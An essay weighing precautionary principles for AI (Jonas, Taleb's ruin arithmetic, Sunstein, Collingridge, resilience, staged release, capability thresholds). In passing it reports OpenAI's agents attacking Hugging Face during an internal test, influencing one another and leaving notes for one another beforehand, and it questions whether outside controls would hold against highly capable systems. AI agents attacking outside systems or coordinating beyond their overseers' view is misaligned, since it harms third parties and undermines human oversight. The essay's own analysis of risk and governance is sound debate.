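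Medicine shows that people can safely use what they don't understand, but only with a testing system that AI developers would find hard to copy. Doctors test a new drug on a few dozen volunteers, then on hundreds of patients, then on thousands, and regulators can withdraw it afterwards. AI Impacts suggests that without such caution we would expect frequent accidental deaths. The tests work partly because harm to one patient doesn't spread to the next, and partly because the drug and the human body will be much the same next year. Neither condition holds as well for AI. The agents that attacked Hugging Face influenced one another, and developers replace their models every few months.

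### Using precedent and rejecting it

Arguments about how severe the harm could be involve the same tension between extrapolating from past technologies and stressing how AI differs from them. When someone points out that humanity survived the printing press and the automobile, a common reply is that AI is different.

AgentMa (2026), in *But AI is Different*, describes this as a general pattern in arguments about AI risk. When sceptics say that people have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, the worried side replies that a superintelligence would be far more capable and more alien than any human population. When sceptics say that shortages of computing power will slow down AI research, the worried side replies that a smarter system would find a way around them. AgentMa objects that no evidence could count against such replies. The worried side assumes that the future system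 belongs to no class of past cases and that enough intelligence removes any obstacle, and describes the system so loosely that it can differ from any comparison in whatever way suits the argument. As a result, people who agree on all the facts can put the risk at 1% or at 50%.

AgentMa also doubts that abstract reasoning can do better than precedent. Historians have full archives and still disagree about what ended slavery, and using general ideas about intelligence to predict a system that doesn't exist yet should be harder.

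In a comment under the essay, Luci, which describes itself as an autonomous AI agent, pointed out that if nobody can show that AI falls outside the class of past technologies, nobody can show that it belongs there either. A human commenter argued that precedent is good evidence for some questions but poor evidence for others. On this view, the history of electricity may help us predict how fast AI will spread through the economy, but it is little help in predicting whether AI will automate all mental work, because AI has a much clearer way of doing so than electricity or television had.

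I think the best answer separates a claim about people from a claim about the technology. A surveyor who has often misjudged the depth of rivers has good reason to expect another mistake, especially at an unusual river, but he can't use his record to work out how deep it is. The failures of bridge designers and chemists are evidence that able people overlook dangers, and it is consistent to add that AI will give them more to overlook. But these precedents don't show how severe the dangers will be. No past technology came close to causing extinction through a side effect that nobody had thought of, so anyone who expects that from AI needs separate evidence about how it would happen. To meet AgentMa's objection, they should also state in advance which observations would change their mind.

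Sceptics rely on precedent too. *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary*, from the American technology think tank ITIF, argues that about half a dozen general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and motorised transport, brought benefits that far outweighed their harms, and that people will manage AI in much the same way. This record is reasonable evidence about ordinary harms but very weak evidence about rare disasters, because it covers so few cases. If each of six technologies had carried a 10% chance of destroying civilisation, the chance of surviving all six would still have been about 53%.

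### Jonas and the worse forecast

Some philosophers have argued that caution can be justified without knowing how likely serious harm is. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas proposed that when nobody can calculate the odds, and there are credible forecasts of both great benefits and disaster, people should give priority to the forecast of disaster.

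Jonas had several reasons for caution. Evolution proceeds by small steps and can go wrong many times without disaster, whereas modern technology takes a few enormous steps. Technologies also gain momentum, so people who are free to begin a development may not be free to stop it. Above all, Jonas thought that nobody has the right to gamble with the existence of humanity, because future generations do not belong to anyone in the way that a person's savings do. As the one exception, he allowed leaders to take extreme risks to avert a supreme evil, but never merely to make life better.

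Because this rule doesn't require probabilities, it is attractive for a technology that nobody can predict, but it is also hard to apply. Jonas wanted the bad forecast to be more than a fantasy, but he gave no clear standard for how credible it must be, and one can imagine almost anything leading to disaster, including doing without AI. For example, someone could describe a future pandemic that only an AI-designed vaccine would have stopped, and then appeal to the exception.

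### The arithmetic of ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, gave the same concern a mathematical form. They start from ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery, like that of a gambler who has lost everything and can't return to the table. Mathematicians call such a point an absorbing barrier. If each risky step has a probability *p* of ruin, and the steps are independent, the chance of surviving *n* of them is

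(1 − *p*)^*n*.

Someone who takes a 1% risk of ruin 100 times has only about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of surviving. A risk that seems acceptable once will seem acceptable the next time, so people may keep taking it. Taleb and colleagues argue that even a one-in-ten-thousand risk leads almost certainly to ruin if taken often enough, so people should treat any real risk of total ruin as if ruin were inevitable.

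The 37% depends on several assumptions, and changing them makes a large difference.

| Assumption about the 100 steps | Chance of surviving them all |
|---|---|
| Each has a 1% risk | 37% |
| Each has a risk of one in ten thousand | 99% |
| The risk starts at 1% and halves each time | 98% |
| There is an even chance that every step has a 2% risk or that none has any | 57% |

The third row describes people who learn from each step how to make the next one safer, so ruin is far from inevitable even if they keep taking steps forever. The last row describes someone who doesn't know whether the danger is real. Her risk on the first step is 1%, the same as in the first row, but the steps are not independent from her point of view, because each one she survives makes it more likely that there was never any danger. This seems closer to the situation with AI than the first row does.

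The example also takes the 1% for granted. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, published by From the New World, disputes the common intuition that a moderate disaster in the past implies at least a 1% chance of an unprecedented one that is orders of magnitude worse. The objection seems logically right, and even 1% is a strong claim about an event that has never happened.

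Taleb and colleagues have a second argument, which doesn't depend on repetition. Ruin is permanent, so they count its harm as infinite. Any chance of ruin above zero then carries infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh. But this treats a 10% chance of ruin and a one-in-a-billion chance as equally bad. It also gives no guidance when every option carries some chance of ruin. Suppose that humanity faces a 0.1% chance of ruin each year from other causes, and that a new technology would remove this danger but carry a one-time 1% chance of ruin itself. Humanity would have a 99% chance of surviving the next century with the technology and about a 90% chance without it. Both options carry infinite expected harm, but the technology is the sensible choice because it gives humanity better odds of survival.

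Taleb and colleagues would distrust that example, since they think that adding a technology to fix a danger usually creates new dangers. They would rather remove the cause of the danger. They also argue that natural risks are practically zero at the scale of the planet, because life has survived an immense number of natural variations over three billion years. Neither point applies to dangers that people have already created and can't easily remove, such as nuclear weapons.

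They limited their principle to harm that could spread through a whole system, and considered ordinary weighing of costs and benefits enough when damage stays local. They therefore excluded vaccines and small amounts of nuclear power, but included genetically modified crops, because such crops can spread and interbreed with wild plants. Their paper doesn't discuss AI. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives a reason to include it: a small defect in one widely used model can affect everything that other companies have built on it.

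But a defect can be widespread without being ruinous, and to tell the difference, people have to know something about how the harm would spread and what would stop it. The ruin argument therefore needs at least a rough forecast of the kind of harm, so pure unpredictability isn't enough to support it. People have sometimes managed to make forecasts of this sort.

### Sunstein's objection

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) argued that strong precaution fails even as a decision rule. He accepted weak versions like that of the 1992 Rio Declaration, in which governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. He suggested matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify research, somewhat stronger evidence telling the public,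 and still stronger evidence controls.

The strong version of the precautionary principle requires a government to regulate whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Sunstein objects that this "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". Long trials protect patients from dangerous drugs, but people die waiting for good ones. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Banning genetically modified food may prevent some unknown harm but also keep vitamin-enriched rice from malnourished children. In each case, either choice poses a possible risk to health, so the principle prohibits both.

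Sunstein gave three reasons why people still feel that the principle gives clear advice. They mind losing what they have more than missing a gain, they tend to believe that nature is benign, and they focus on dangers that come easily to mind. A new technology then looks like the only risky option, because people overlook the risks of doing without it.

Taleb and colleagues replied that Sunstein fails to distinguish local harm from global ruin. A person who crosses the road risks only his own life. This answers part of Sunstein's objection. If only one of the options could end in ruin, a rule against ruin forbids that option and allows the rest, so it isn't paralysing. But in Sunstein's examples the harms on both sides are mostly limited, and he is right that precaution alone can't decide those cases.

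Most decisions about AI lie somewhere in between. Suppose that a more capable system would lead to a cure that saves a million lives a year, and that a government delays the system for two years. The cure still arrives, but two million people die in the meantime. A supporter of the delay has to argue that it would lower the chance of something much worse by enough to justify those deaths. For a disaster that would kill eight billion people, a reduction of one in 4,000 would be enough, even without counting future generations. That is a small reduction, but the supporter still has to give a reason to expect it beyond AI being unpredictable, and the reason would have to be something people could do in those two years, such as running a test or building a safeguard.

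### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting for better evidence also has drawbacks, as the history of leaded petrol showed. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a researcher at Aston University in England, described a dilemma. A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody can yet foresee well enough what needs changing. By the time its effects are clear, people have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive.

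If someone has already described a danger, the dilemma may be only a matter of cost. Suppose a company can correct a possible fault for $1 million before release or for $100 million afterwards, and thinks there is a 5% chance that the fault exists. Waiting costs $5 million on average, so the company should correct it now, even though it will probably be spending the money on a fault that doesn't exist. Kolt and colleagues make a similar point about epidemics. Closing a border is most useful early, when a disease has hardly spread and the evidence is still poor, and achieves much less by the time the evidence improves.

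That calculation doesn't help with a fault that nobody has thought of. The company can't pay to correct such a fault, only to stay able to change course, which was roughly Collingridge's advice. He recommended technologies that people can change cheaply, decisions that don't all depend on one authority, and development slow enough for people to learn from mistakes while they are still small. He also advised against technologies that don't allow this kind of trial and error.

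Whether AI allows this depends largely on how quickly people come to rely on it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect that to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they note that electric power barely raised American productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around it. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest users set the pace, not the most careful ones. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to approve it. Both claims can be true, since individuals can adopt a tool quickly while institutions change slowly. But Collingridge's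 problem is dependence, which can grow through individual habits without any official decision.

### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor think both precaution and advance risk analysis suit AI badly, because it is hard to identify the risks before people use a system. They recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong. Their example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving away passwords. A developer can't easily stop a model from writing such emails, because a persuasive message may be ordinary marketing. A good email filter works whether a person or a machine wrote the message, so the people who built it didn't need to foresee language models.

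Resilience is therefore a natural response to unforeseen harm. Many of its measures would be useful whatever AI turns out to be like. These include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, a duty to report incidents and more technical experts in government. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which tries to restrict powerful AI to a few organisations. They argue that if everyone depends on a few models, a single flaw or theft can do damage everywhere.

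They admit that some of their measures could make things worse if they are wrong about AI. Publishing models for anyone to use spreads power and helps defenders, but it would also make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend adopting such measures cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course is difficult with published models, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

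They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the matter. They consider nuclear war a different kind of risk because further research is unlikely to resolve the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project denies that the two kinds of risk differ sharply. Forecasters also disagree about the risk of nuclear war. On Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of one before 2050 below 16%, and another quarter put it above 40%.

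The group's main complaint is that people who are very uncertain about a danger often act as if they were sure of safety. Its example is early March 2020, when some commentators expected COVID-19 to keep spreading exponentially and others trusted the base rate, since most outbreaks die out. The group also mentions the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, which came to nothing. But one famous success and one famous failure can't show how often such warnings are right, and neither could the European review of false alarms. The complaint is also a little unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor, who want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a major goal, much as astronomers responded to the asteroid by pointing more telescopes at it.

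A more serious disagreement is about how capable AI will become. The AI Futures Project accepts that outside controls are valuable while AI is close to the human level, partly because they provide more time. It doubts that they would work against much more capable systems, just as a good password protects people from ordinary criminals but not from a determined intelligence agency. Narayanan and Kapoor expect human abilities to be near the limit of what is possible in some important areas, and predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a later critique, lists these among the predictions that events have falsified or soon will. If the critique is right, there is less reason to think that resilience is enough, though this doesn't refute the case for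 resilience.

Resilience also has a limit that doesn't depend on anyone's forecast, because it works by helping people recover, and recovery from ruin is impossible by definition. Measures that stop harm from spreading, such as keeping a power grid's controls off the internet, are useful against both recoverable harm and ruin. Taleb and colleagues also recommend barriers of this kind.

### Staged release

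Another way to learn about a system's risks while limiting the harm is to release it to a few people first. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared people would use the model to produce fake news and spam. It published the smallest version in February and watched for misuse. By November, when it published the largest, it had found no strong evidence of any.

Like a drug trial, the method has intermediate stages that can catch rare harms a small test misses. If a harm affects three in 1,000 users, independently of one another, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 5% chance of missing it completely. A further stage with 100,000 users would almost certainly reveal it after about 300 cases, compared with 300,000 if the company had gone straight to 100 million users.

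Small trials are much worse at revealing harms that depend on scale. Suppose a model unfairly rejects certain job applicants. They can apply elsewhere if only one company uses it, but they may not find work at all if nearly every company does, and no trial at a single company would show this. Slow harms can also go undetected, as lead poisoning did, if each stage lasts only a few months. And staged release can't prevent harm that happens before release, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

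### Thresholds for listed dangers

Leading developers also commit to strengthening safeguards if a model reaches certain capability thresholds. These thresholds avoid part of Collingridge's dilemma, because the company decides what it will do before it has a finished product to sell. They also tie caution to test results rather than vague fears, and a clear result is hard for the company to ignore.

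The weakness is that somebody has to choose the abilities. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. To join the list, a danger has to meet several conditions, including being plausible and measurable. These conditions are sensible for a testing programme, but they leave unlisted dangers without a threshold, however much probability the company assigns to them. A model could stay below every threshold and still do something terrible that isn't on the list.

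European law has a similar gap. The EU's AI Act defines a systemic risk by its "actual or reasonably foreseeable" negative effects, and Kolt and colleagues object that this largely leaves out the unpredictable ways harm can spread between connected systems. Limiting the definition to foreseeable effects makes sense for assigning blame, as in liability law, but regulation can also include rules that serve other purposes. Kolt and colleagues want regulators who can act early, on a large scale and on incomplete information, and who revise their rules as they learn. They note that existing frameworks, including the AI Act, allow revisions but don't specify what information should prompt them.

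One answer could be for a company to treat surprise as a warning, and commit to pausing a test whenever a model does much better than forecast on any benchmark or agents behave in a way that isn't on its list of known problems. The company wouldn't have to describe the danger beforehand, but it would have to record what it expected. OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another in May 2026, about two months before the attack, and a rule like this might have led someone to stop and ask why. The drawback would be false alarms. Large models do odd things every day, and a company that paused for all of them would never finish a test, so its staff would still have to judge which surprises matter.
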